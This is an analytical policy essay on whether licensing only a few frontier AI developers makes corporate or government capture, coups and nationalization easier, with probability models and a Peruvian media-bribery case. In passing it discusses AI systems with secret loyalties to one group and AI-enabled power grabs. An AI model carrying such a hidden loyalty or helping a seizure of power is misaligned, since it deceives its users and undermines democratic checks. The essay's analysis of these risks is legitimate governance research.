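# Whether Licensing Only a Few AI Developers Makes Coups and Nationalization Easier

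## The claim and the terms it uses

AI licensing would require companies to get government permission before building or releasing the most capable AI systems. It is usually compared to aircraft certification. Boeing, for example, cannot put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for an AI licensing agency. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) replied that licences would be impractical and anti-competitive, but accepted the need for standards and a dedicated regulator. Licensing came up again in 2026, after OpenAI's rival Anthropic built a model called Mythos that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

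Most objections to licensing concern cost, delay and lost innovation, but a less familiar one concerns political power. If the law lets only a few firms work at the frontier, then anyone who wants to control the most capable AI, whether a chief executive or a president, has only a few firms to take over. Defenders of licensing answer that a few firms are also easier to watch and guard.

### The argument and the reply

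Critics rarely write the argument out in steps. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Licensing reduces the number of frontier developers, meaning the companies or projects that train AI models at or near the most capable level in existence.
2. With fewer frontier developers, there are fewer organisations that somebody would have to seize in order to control the most capable AI.
3. Seizure therefore becomes easier, or more decisive when it succeeds.

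The reply has the same shape:

1. Licensing reduces the number of frontier developers, or at least gives the state a list of them.
2. Regulators and security agencies can watch a short list of developers more closely, and protect them better, than a long one.
3. Seizure therefore becomes harder to prepare in secret and harder to carry out.

Licensing could make a takeover more decisive without making it easier. Suppose there are fifteen equally strong developers. A plotter who takes over one of them controls a fifteenth of frontier capability and faces fourteen rivals. If there are only three developers, the same plotter controls a third and faces two rivals. That share is five times larger, but its size doesn't make the takeover itself any easier, and if the three firms have better guards, it may be harder. So licensing might make takeovers rarer but worse. This example depends on the developers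 being equally strong. If one is far ahead, fourteen weaker ones may do little to restrain whoever controls it.

The reply depends heavily on who oversees the developers. An attentive government helps guard against a rogue executive or a foreign spy, but a president who wants the systems for personal ends could use the same inspectors and the same power to withhold approval to gain access to them. Much of the disagreement is about which of these people to fear more.

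### What counts as licensing

A licensing regime requires developers to get government permission to train, keep or release models above some threshold. It may or may not cap the number of licences. New York capped its taxis for decades by issuing a fixed number of medallions, whereas the FAA will certify any airliner that passes its tests. An AI licensing regime without a cap could still reduce the number of developers indirectly, through compliance costs or refusals.

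*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a regime modeled on the FAA's. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds, and Amodei wants protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Because a developer above the threshold could not release a model over the government's objection, the regime would be licensing in substance, even if the statute called it something else.

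De facto licensing has no statute behind it. It is voluntary on paper, but in practice developers cannot release a model without official consent. Lighter rules can also become licences over time. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes the standard example, China. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it required public generative AI services to pass security assessments and register before launch. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and "core socialist values", so developers needed permission to register. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, feared a similar change in Washington, where the White House was reportedly considering a plan to give security agencies first access to new models.

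### What counts as capture

A point of capture is an organisation that someone could seize to gain control of frontier AI systems. A frontier developer qualifies because it has the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), access to enough computing power to run them, and the staff who can train the next model. Seizing the developer puts this existing operation under new control, whereas someone who steals a copy of the weights and has enough chips can run the model while the developer continues to control its own copy.

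Control over AI is also concentrated among the companies that supply computing capacity and chips. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Licensing developers would not directly change either number. Someone who can cut off the chips or the data centres may not need to seize a developer, which limits the protection that having many developers could offer.

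Capture can come from inside a company or from the state:

- Insider capture means that executives or staff of a developer turn its systems to their own ends, outside legitimate control. One route is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users.
- Government capture means that officials gain control of a developer's systems and use it beyond lawful and accountable limits. Control alone is not enough. A defence contract or a court order gives officials some say over a company's models without amounting to capture.

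Stead and Hobbs write that control over AI systems could shift at once through hacking, through loyalties that somebody builds into the systems, or through a seizure by "policy, force or coercion". Policy matters to the licensing debate because a government with the right legal powers might never need force.

Regulatory capture is a separate idea, despite the similar name. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) describes it as indirect collusion between government officials and corporate leaders to preserve their interests. Usually, a company gets its regulator to favor it and keeps competitors out. This may help produce a market with few developers, but it doesn't involve seizing anything, and evidence that an industry influences its regulator doesn't show that a government could commandeer the industry.

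### Coups and nationalization

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In an executive coup, the group's leader already heads the government and removes the checks on their power. Taking over an AI company could be a step towards either kind of coup, but is not itself a coup. A company's chief executive might use the captured AI systems against the state, or a president might use them against the courts and the legislature.

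Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and democracies only rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is still worried because power grabs have so far required many people to help or at least stand aside, while a small group with a huge AI workforce might need no human help. Even then, it notes, a group that seized power at one institution would still be far from controlling everything that matters.

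Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, and it can be entirely lawful and democratic. A legislature can vote for it and compensate the owners, as the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the government should convert the two companies into "national labs operated under democratic control" if they fail in the financial markets. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. Either policy could be bad without being a coup.

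The fear of capture extends to nationalization because of what the state could do as an owner. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a president could press companies the government partly owns to serve political goals, while presenting the pressure as stewardship of the public's investment. The claim that licensing makes nationalization easier is therefore an objection only for people who already expect the state to misuse what it owns. Supporters of public ownership might count it in licensing's favour.

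Soft nationalization means state control over a company's main decisions while the company stays privately owned. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses the phrase differently, for equity stakes and wealth-sharing "partnerships". A government might own a tenth of a company's shares and have no say in its decisions, or decide which customers may use a model without owning any shares. Because the worry is about control, the first definition is more useful here. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and the difference between these two definitions supports that.

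Licensing can gradually become soft nationalization. If a company only has to pass a test of whether its model helps people make bioweapons, it still makes nearly all of its own decisions. Loesel imagines the government adding conditions, from proof that a model will not help to build a cyberweapon to an explanation of "why your model disagrees with federal policy". If officials could also choose the company's customers, the state would be making its main decisions without owning any shares.

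### Who holds which view

*A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both* states the critics' case most bluntly: "An A.I. oligopoly will be easily captured by political forces, and vice versa." Its examples are political pressure on social media companies and the adoption of environmental and social investing by the three big index funds. Both involved influence over concentrated industries, but in neither did anyone take control of a company, so they support a weaker claim than "captured" suggests.

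In Loesel's version, a government that stands between a developer and its revenue has the leverage to extract concessions, and a choke point that one administration builds with good intentions will become "a tool of political power for the administration that inherits it". This is a serious argument, but it does not depend on the number of developers, because an official who can refuse a licence has leverage over fifteen as well as over three. It is an argument against mandatory permission itself, and Loesel's alternative is voluntary testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department.

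Thierer often comes close to this argument. In June 2026, he wrote that a decentralized AI ecosystem with many competing models provides "important safeguards against concentrated power". But he was arguing against nationalization, and he expects state ownership to bring licensing with it, whereas the argument above is that licensing makes state control easier. His most relevant example does concern licences. He accuses Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening to revoke broadcasters' licences out of anger at their coverage. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported in 2023 that he objected to licensing itself because it would stifle innovation, because he doubted that China would follow the same rules, and because catching unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" surveillance.

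In August 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Dario Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei rejects that framing. He concedes that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributes this to its need for computing power, not to regulation, and argues that institutions such as courts can spread power out (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). In his June essay, he also doubts that AI can "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He and his critics share more of the fear of concentrated power than Sacks's wording implies, but they disagree about whether a regulator with a veto adds a check on that power or removes one.

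Earlier arguments for licensing focused on accidents and misuse. The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered licences for frontier models as one way to make developers comply with safety standards, alongside enforcement powers for supervisory authorities. It focused on dangerous capabilities that a developer might fail to notice or contain. The claim that a small number of firms is easier to defend against a takeover is largely a later reply to critics.

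Some of the critics accept part of that reply. Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas and wants many more competitors at the frontier, concedes that having many labs may make loss of control and theft of model weights more likely. He would still take those risks, because he regards stagnation and regulatory capture as certain in a concentrated market and the other dangers as only possible. "Certain" is too strong for a conclusion he draws from two industries, the telegraph and pharmaceuticals, but the trade-off he describes is the right one to examine.

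### Licensing and centralization

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published work on concentrated AI development and coups. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work. The researchers' best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain and call the piece a rough research note.

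The researchers use "centralization" to mean that a single project does all the pre-training, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a frontier model. Rules that restrict new training runs do not count as centralization, so it would be a mistake to cite their work against licensing. They list "requiring approval of a centralized body to train significantly more capable AI" among the ways to govern several projects well. Such approval is a licence, and they suggest it to keep rival developers from cutting corners on safety.

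A finding about one project versus several does not necessarily apply to five versus fifteen. Some of the risks Forethought sees in a merger arise only if the merged project has no rivals. A lone project has no competitor with the expertise to expose a secret loyalty, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems instead of keeping them for itself. Five developers that really compete would still provide both checks, perhaps nearly as well as fifteen. Another risk grows as the number of projects falls, because a president has limited attention and each remaining project is likely to be more closely tied to the government. Going from fifteen developers to five could increase that risk even if both checks remained.

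A licensing regime would still end in centralization if only one developer could meet the standard, or if the authority refused everyone else. Forethought's case against centralization would then apply to it in full.

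## How licensing changes the number of frontier developers

Whether licensing reduces the number of frontier developers depends on the licence requirements and on how many developers there would be without licensing. For example, if only four companies could afford to compete, licensing those four would not reduce the number.

### How a licence can thin the field

Much of the cost of complying with a licence is fixed. A developer has to test its model, document the results and employ people to deal with the regulator, and this costs roughly the same whether it has one million customers or a hundred million. Suppose, to use invented figures, that compliance costs $50 million a year. That is one percent of what a company spends on training if its training budget is $5 billion a year, but a quarter for a challenger that spends $200 million, which might put off investors. It therefore matters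 who needs a licence. If only the very largest training runs require one, the developers affected already spend far more on computing than they would on compliance. Compliance costs do more damage when they fall on companies that are still growing.

Licensing can also hurt smaller developers through delay. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think a US requirement for government approval before developers train or release a model could survive in court, but they warn of a "mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and AI progress". If every developer has to wait the same thirty days, their order and the gaps between them stay the same, but smaller developers have less money to cover the wait. A company with several products on sale still has income during a review, whereas a start-up earns nothing from a model that is awaiting approval. If the licence covers release but not internal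 use, a leading company can also use the unreleased model for its own research while it waits.

A freeze on new training would be an extreme form of delay. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power while many others are trying to catch up. This is plausible if the freeze also applies to the companies that are behind. If only the leaders must stop and others may continue up to the leaders' level, the number of frontier developers should grow.

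Officials with discretion over licences could remove a developer from the market outright. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Discretion can also deter companies that are never refused a licence, because they cannot plan for rules they don't know. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay from the Washington think tank FAI, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including officials. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the benchmark for deciding which models the US system covers is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. All this favours companies that already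 have staff in Washington. It does not reliably favour the leading developers, since the first company whose models the administration forced off the market was Anthropic, one of the strongest in the world.

Incumbents can also lobby for rules that suit them. Regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of AI specialists in the federal government. The companies' advice reflects their own interests, and each company has far more at stake in a given clause than any member of the public does. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, as "state-controlled". If a licensing authority accepted that description as grounds for refusing a license, OpenAI would have one fewer competitor. This is evidence that incumbents have a motive and an opportunity to shape the rules, but not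 that they succeed. Washington debated a ban affecting open models in 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model or choose who uses it. A licence that required the developer to be able to do either would rule out these open-weight releases, however much the developer spent on compliance.

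### Evidence from a privacy law

Chilson (2025) argued in testimony to the House of Representatives that policymakers could best expand competition in AI by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones. No AI licensing regime has existed long enough to test this, but economists have studied how tighter rules affected another market.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018, raised the cost and legal risk of handling personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 top websites' use of vendors for technology such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were relatively more likely to keep the top vendors, and the concentration of the vendor market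 rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from vendors that use personal data. The law affects those vendors most, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause.

In an earlier presentation, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) offered two possible explanations: larger firms have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer larger vendors because their products are better. If the second is right, a market could become more concentrated whenever customers cut back on suppliers, even if compliance cost the suppliers nothing.

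The study is good evidence that a rule can favour the largest companies even when it applies to everyone. It carries over to AI licensing only in part:

- GDPR is not a licence. No vendor needed permission to operate, and it was customers who dropped the smaller vendors. Businesses choosing an AI supplier might do the same if they thought a small developer was more likely to lose its licence, but nobody has measured that.
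- The vendor market had many small firms to lose. Frontier AI has few firms, and most of them can easily afford lawyers.
- Concentration is about market shares. A vendor that loses half its websites may still be in business, so a 17% rise in concentration does not mean 17% fewer companies.
- The headline figures describe the first week. The trade publication AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* presents the harm as short-term, whereas the worry about AI licensing is that the field stays narrow for years.

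So the direction of the effect probably carries over, at least for companies some way below the frontier, but the size does not.

### Three licence designs

Amodei's FAA-style proposal is a threshold licence under which any developer whose models pass the tests may operate, so the number of developers can grow as long as newcomers qualify. How many developers need a licence depends partly on whether the threshold moves. As Conner describes it, the US system of 2026 covers models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so a developer six months behind might need no approval. A threshold fixed at a set amount of computing power would cover more developers every year as chips improved, including many far from the frontier.

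A cap on the number of licences can keep out qualified developers. A cap of five has no effect while only four companies can compete, but once five hold licences, a sixth cannot join, even if falling costs would allow it to compete. The cap also gives the five holders a valuable asset to protect. New York's taxi medallions came to sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, which gave their owners a strong incentive to oppose new ones. AI companies with capped licences would have the same incentive and much larger lobbying budgets.

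A government could reduce the field to one frontier developer without refusing anyone a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a US-led partnership between allied governments and private companies, which in its last phase could absorb the remaining private and national projects. Private developers would not be banned from frontier training, but chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and possibly to nobody else. Companies that stayed outside could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. The paper estimates that the plan would take the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Any plan that gives one buyer priority for chips could have a similar effect, with or without licensing.

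### Concentration that would happen anyway

That estimate starts from four projects, which suggests that the field had mostly narrowed before anyone required a licence. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) notes that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that most organisations cannot attempt it. The developer also has to pay for the training before selling anything.

High fixed costs and low marginal costs favour the developer with the most customers. If a model costs *F* to train and *c* a year to serve to each customer, a developer with *q* customers has an average first-year cost of *F*/*q* + *c* per customer. If *F* is $2 billion and *c* is $50, that average is $70 for a developer with 100 million customers and $250 for one with 10 million. The smaller developer can't match the larger one's price without losing money, even if its model is just as good. When a new generation of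 models costs more to train, *F* rises, and so does the number of customers a developer needs to compete. The advantage is smaller than in ordinary software, because every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, but it is still large.

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the AI industry "seems poised to become less competitive over time", partly for reasons like these. Companies that own data centres also have an advantage. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how developers need ever more computing power and so depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can profit whichever developer does best.

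AI could also widen the leaders' advantage by speeding up AI research. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, so its lead may grow. Followers can get some of the same help, but only from models the leader has decided to sell. Public data don't show the leaders pulling away yet. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. This is weak evidence against a widening lead, since it leaves out models the leading companies use only internally.

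A financial crash could also reduce the number of frontier developers. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, draws on the history of the railroads to warn that the dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also considers consolidation after a bust, but suggests that open-weight models might survive it for others to build on.

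Concentration is not inevitable. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, says in *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers?* that there are many ways to build AI, some of them more efficient. She says the industry prefers scale partly because the cloud companies that have dominated it can afford it more easily than smaller competitors can.

### Developers at the frontier in late 2026

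The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the best a developer must be to count. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead other US companies. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as developing frontier models, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so a strict count gives three developers and a generous one at least eight. A review of 2025 by Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models and found the open-weight market far more crowded.

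In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

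Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its lag then grew by a day each day, as any model's does until a better one replaces it. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

Other measurements show a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry found a gap of six to seven months on cyber capabilities alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with published questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Secret questions are probably the better guide, because no developer can have trained on them.

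Even these figures may understate the gap that matters for capture. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which anyone who seized a developer would also get. The best open-weight developers appear to be between three and ten months behind what the public can buy, and an unknown distance behind what the leading companies have.

### Four futures for the market

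The number of developers could rise or fall. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) found meaningful concentration among model developers but "significant uncertainty" about how that market would evolve. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios for the market, which depend on how interchangeable AI models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

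| | Building a model is cheap | Building a model is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | Generic AI: costs fall sharply and more companies catch up with the frontier | Brent Crude AI: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can produce them |
| Models differ | Specialized Frontiers: there are many frontiers, each in a field where particular data gives a lasting advantage | Big AI: each generation needs more chips, data and money, and only the giants can continue |

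In the Brent Crude AI and Big AI scenarios, costs would limit the frontier to a handful of companies, so a licence open to anyone who qualified would probably exclude few others. In Generic AI, many companies could reach the frontier, and a cap on licences or a high fixed cost might keep out most of them. The effect in Specialized Frontiers is harder to judge, because there would be many developers in total but perhaps only one or two in a given field. A licence aimed at biological risks, for example, might reduce the number of developers in biology without affecting other fields.

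Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, treats none of the four scenarios as settled, but he argues that the assumptions behind the leading labs' valuations hold only in Big AI. Investors in those labs are therefore betting on a concentrated market, which is some evidence that one is coming, though investors have been wrong about technology before. Gahntz also finds that suppliers of chips and computing power benefit in all four scenarios, so they would remain a potential point of control even under Generic AI.

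### The field without licensing

If costs alone leave four companies at the frontier and all four get licences, licensing hardly changes the number of targets, so it adds little to the risk of capture in that way. If costs fell far enough for twelve companies to compete, a regime that still licensed only four would exclude the other eight.

Late 2026 looks more like the first case. Three companies lead, and they built most of that lead before the US government required anyone's consent. A threshold licence with clear rules would probably change little at the top of the field. Letting officials refuse licences at their discretion is a bigger concern even now, because refusing one company would remove a third of the leading developers.

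The followers are only months behind the leaders and have more to lose from a licence. American rules could keep Moonshot's models off the US market but would not by themselves reduce the number of developers worldwide. Amazon is subject to American law, so a release standard that no open-weight model could meet would stop it from publishing an open-weight successor to Ergo, although it could still sell access to a closed one. Smaller open-weight developers might not have the computing capacity to sell access. A cap, or a rule that shut out open weights, might exclude almost nobody from the frontier in its first year. If training then became cheap, as in Generic AI, the same rule would hold back most of the field, and the companies it protected would lobby to keep it.

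## How the risk of capture varies with the number of developers

If licensing cut the number of frontier developers from ten to three, the effect on the risk of capture would depend on how many developers a plotter or government needed to control. A plotter looking for one badly guarded company would have fewer to choose from, but a ruler who wanted control of every frontier system would have fewer companies to take over.

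### One developer, a majority or all of them

Someone who only wants a very capable AI system, for example to help plan a coup, may need to capture just one developer. If the remaining developers are likely to help the opposing side, that person may need to control more than half of frontier capability. A ruler who wants nobody else to have frontier AI needs to control all of it.

To compare these cases, suppose there are *n* equally strong developers, and each has the same probability *p* of falling to a seizer over some period, such as a decade. Suppose also that the captures are independent, so the fall of one developer makes the fall of another neither more nor less likely. Then:

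- The probability that all of them fall is *p*ⁿ.
- The probability that they all survive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one falls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
- The probability that exactly *k* of them fall is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* developers out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above half of *n* gives the probability that a majority falls.

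Nobody knows the real value of *p*. With an invented figure of 5%, the results are:

| Developers | At least one falls | A majority falls | All fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0003% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

Going from ten developers to three cuts the chance that at least one is captured from 40% to 14%. It also makes the capture of a majority about 2,600 times more likely, though still unlikely.

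The average share of frontier capability captured is 5% in every row, but with more developers, small losses are more frequent and large ones are rarer. If the harm from capture were proportional to the share captured, the number of developers wouldn't matter. Ten developers are safer than one if capturing the whole frontier is more than ten times as bad as capturing a tenth of it, but less safe if a tenth is enough to do most of the damage. I think much of the dispute about licensing and capture is about how harm grows with the share captured.

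The percentages in the table are chances of losing companies, which are different from the chance of losing a government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish a catastrophe. A case for catastrophe must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. That is harder to explain when nine strong developers remain outside the seizer's control.

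The table also assumes that the developers are equally strong. If a seizer needs the strongest one, the probability is *p*, however many others there are. That case becomes more likely if automated AI research gives the leading project a huge advantage over its rivals, as *AI-enabled coups* warns it could. The field in late 2026, with three companies in front, is somewhere between one dominant developer and ten equal ones.

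### When one event captures several developers

The least realistic assumption in these formulas is that developers are captured independently. A common cause, such as a government order to all developers, could capture several at once. Suppose an event that captures every developer happens with probability *c*, and that otherwise they are captured independently as before. The probability that all of them are captured is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

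With *c* at 2% and *p* still at 5%, a lone developer is captured with probability 6.9%. The probability that every developer is captured is 2.2% with two developers, 2.01% with three and 2.00% with ten. Adding a second developer provides nearly all the protection, and adding more after the third provides almost none, because the risk can't fall below 2% however many developers there are.

Insider capture probably fits the independent case better than nationalization does, because each company has its own executives and staff, and a plot at one need not involve anyone at another. A government can take over all the developers in its territory on the same day. But an American order would not bind Moonshot in China, so the capture of every developer in the world is less likely than the capture of every American one.

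Sharing suppliers can also expose several developers to the same pressure. If ten developers rent computing power from the few cloud providers that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes, someone who controls those providers can put pressure on all ten.

Developers can also share a weakness in their technology. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if many AI agents run on a few similar models, they will share failure modes and security vulnerabilities. The same reasoning applies to companies that build on another developer's open-weight model. A secret loyalty in that model might survive in every version they make, so ten companies could all be compromised through one model.

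In the example, cutting the field from ten developers to three adds about a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of losing them all. If the licensing authority's power over every developer raised *c* from 2% to 3%, the chance would rise by about a percentage point, roughly eighty times as much. The figures are invented, but the second increase would still be larger with quite different ones. For total capture by a government, Loesel's objection to mandatory permission is therefore stronger than the objection about the number of developers.

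### When fewer developers are better or worse defended

So far *p* has stayed the same whatever the number of developers. Defenders of licensing would reject this assumption because they argue that a regulator can protect three companies better than ten. The formulas don't show whether security per company improves, but they do show how much it would have to improve to support the case for licensing.

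If ten developers each have a 5% chance of being captured, the risk of losing at least one is the same as with three developers that each have a 15.7% chance. By this measure, three developers would be safer than ten as long as each was less than about three times as likely to be captured.

The result is reversed for the risk of losing a majority. Three developers with a 15.7% chance of capture each would lose a majority 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.0003% for ten developers with a 5% chance each. To match the ten, each of the three would need a capture probability of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of 5%. Better guards might reduce the risk of theft that much, but it is hard to see how they could do the same for the risk of seizure by the government that employs them.

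Fewer developers could also make each one a bigger target. An online commenter on Forethought's paper about a single Western project gave an example of model weight theft, using admittedly made-up numbers. An attacker has a 50% chance of success against a single project. Against three separate projects, the attacker has to split the effort, which lowers the chance to 33% each, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if splitting the effort lowered each chance to about 21%.

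### The price of silencing every outlet

A seizer can also offer developers money. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how the price depends on the number of targets, in the case of a government that pays news outlets to suppress bad news. The government needs every outlet to stay silent, so the model corresponds to the case in which a seizer needs all the developers.

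In the simplest version, *n* identical outlets have proof that the incumbent is bad. The incumbent privately offers each of them a payment for silence. Outlets that refuse publish the story and split the audience equally. The whole audience is worth *a*, so an outlet that publishes alone earns *a*, and if ten publish, each earns *a*/10. If any outlet publishes, voters learn the truth and remove the incumbent, who values staying in office at *r*.

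If all the other outlets have taken the money, an outlet that refuses is the only one to publish the story and earns *a*, rather than its usual share of the audience, *a*/*n*. The incumbent therefore has to give every outlet a benefit worth *a*. Doing so costs the incumbent τ*a* per outlet, where τ reflects added costs such as the risk of prosecution or the need to disguise a bribe as a favourable policy. The total cost is *n*τ*a*. The incumbent captures the whole industry if this is no more than *r*, and otherwise pays nobody, because silencing only some of the outlets achieves nothing.

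For example, suppose the audience is worth $10 million, each dollar of benefit to an outlet costs the incumbent two dollars, and staying in office is worth $110 million to the incumbent. Each outlet then costs $20 million to silence, so the incumbent would pay to silence five outlets but not six.

Besley and Prat also let the number of outlets depend on the cost of entering the market, and this version is closest to the dispute over licensing. Suppose outlets have an even chance of finding proof, which makes the whole audience worth $5 million on average. If starting an outlet costs $500,000, ten can break even, which is more than the incumbent can afford to bribe. If a permit raises the cost to $1.25 million, only four can break even on audience revenue, and the incumbent can afford to bribe them all. The prospect of bribes would then attract a fifth outlet but not a sixth, so the industry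 would have five outlets and no independent news.

Besley and Prat compare this with data from 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. Corruption was also higher, at 3.5 against 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. This fits the model, but they call the evidence crude and do not treat it as causal. A long-serving ruler has had more opportunity to push independent newspapers out of business, which would produce the same pattern.

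### Peru's television channels

Bribery records from Peru provide evidence of what capture costs. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, bribed judges, politicians and media owners, and kept receipts and videotapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out how much each kind of check on the government was worth to him.

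The largest broadcaster, Channel 4, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 a month under a written contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. Smaller channels received share purchases, business deals and help in court. Channel 9's owner accepted $50,000 to dismiss two journalists. In all, television cost more than $3 million a month. A majority in Congress cost less than $300,000, and the judges cost about $250,000, though that figure is partly a guess.

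McMillan and Zoido explain much of the difference by how many people Montesinos needed. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so he needed ten more votes for a majority and could choose among 69 opposition members. If one asked for too much, he could go to another. He could not do that with television owners, because any widely watched channel that stayed independent could broadcast what the others were hiding. Each owner could therefore hold out for a high price, however many channels Montesinos had already bought. Their bargaining position doesn't explain the whole gap, because owners were also richer than judges and could offer far larger audiences.

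Montesinos could also take over a channel without paying its owner. When Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, began to air investigations of the intelligence service in 1997, the government stripped him of his citizenship. Foreigners could not legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The takeover succeeded despite a political backlash that included street protests in Lima and a resolution in the US House of Representatives.

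Montesinos bribed every channel except Channel N, a cable outlet with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, valued its reputation and may have been impossible to bribe. He may also have thought the channel too small to matter. In September 2000, Channel N repeatedly broadcast a stolen tape of him paying an opposition congressman $15,000 to change sides. Activists put up large screens in the streets so people without cable could watch. The bribed channels then began to show the tape too, and the government collapsed.

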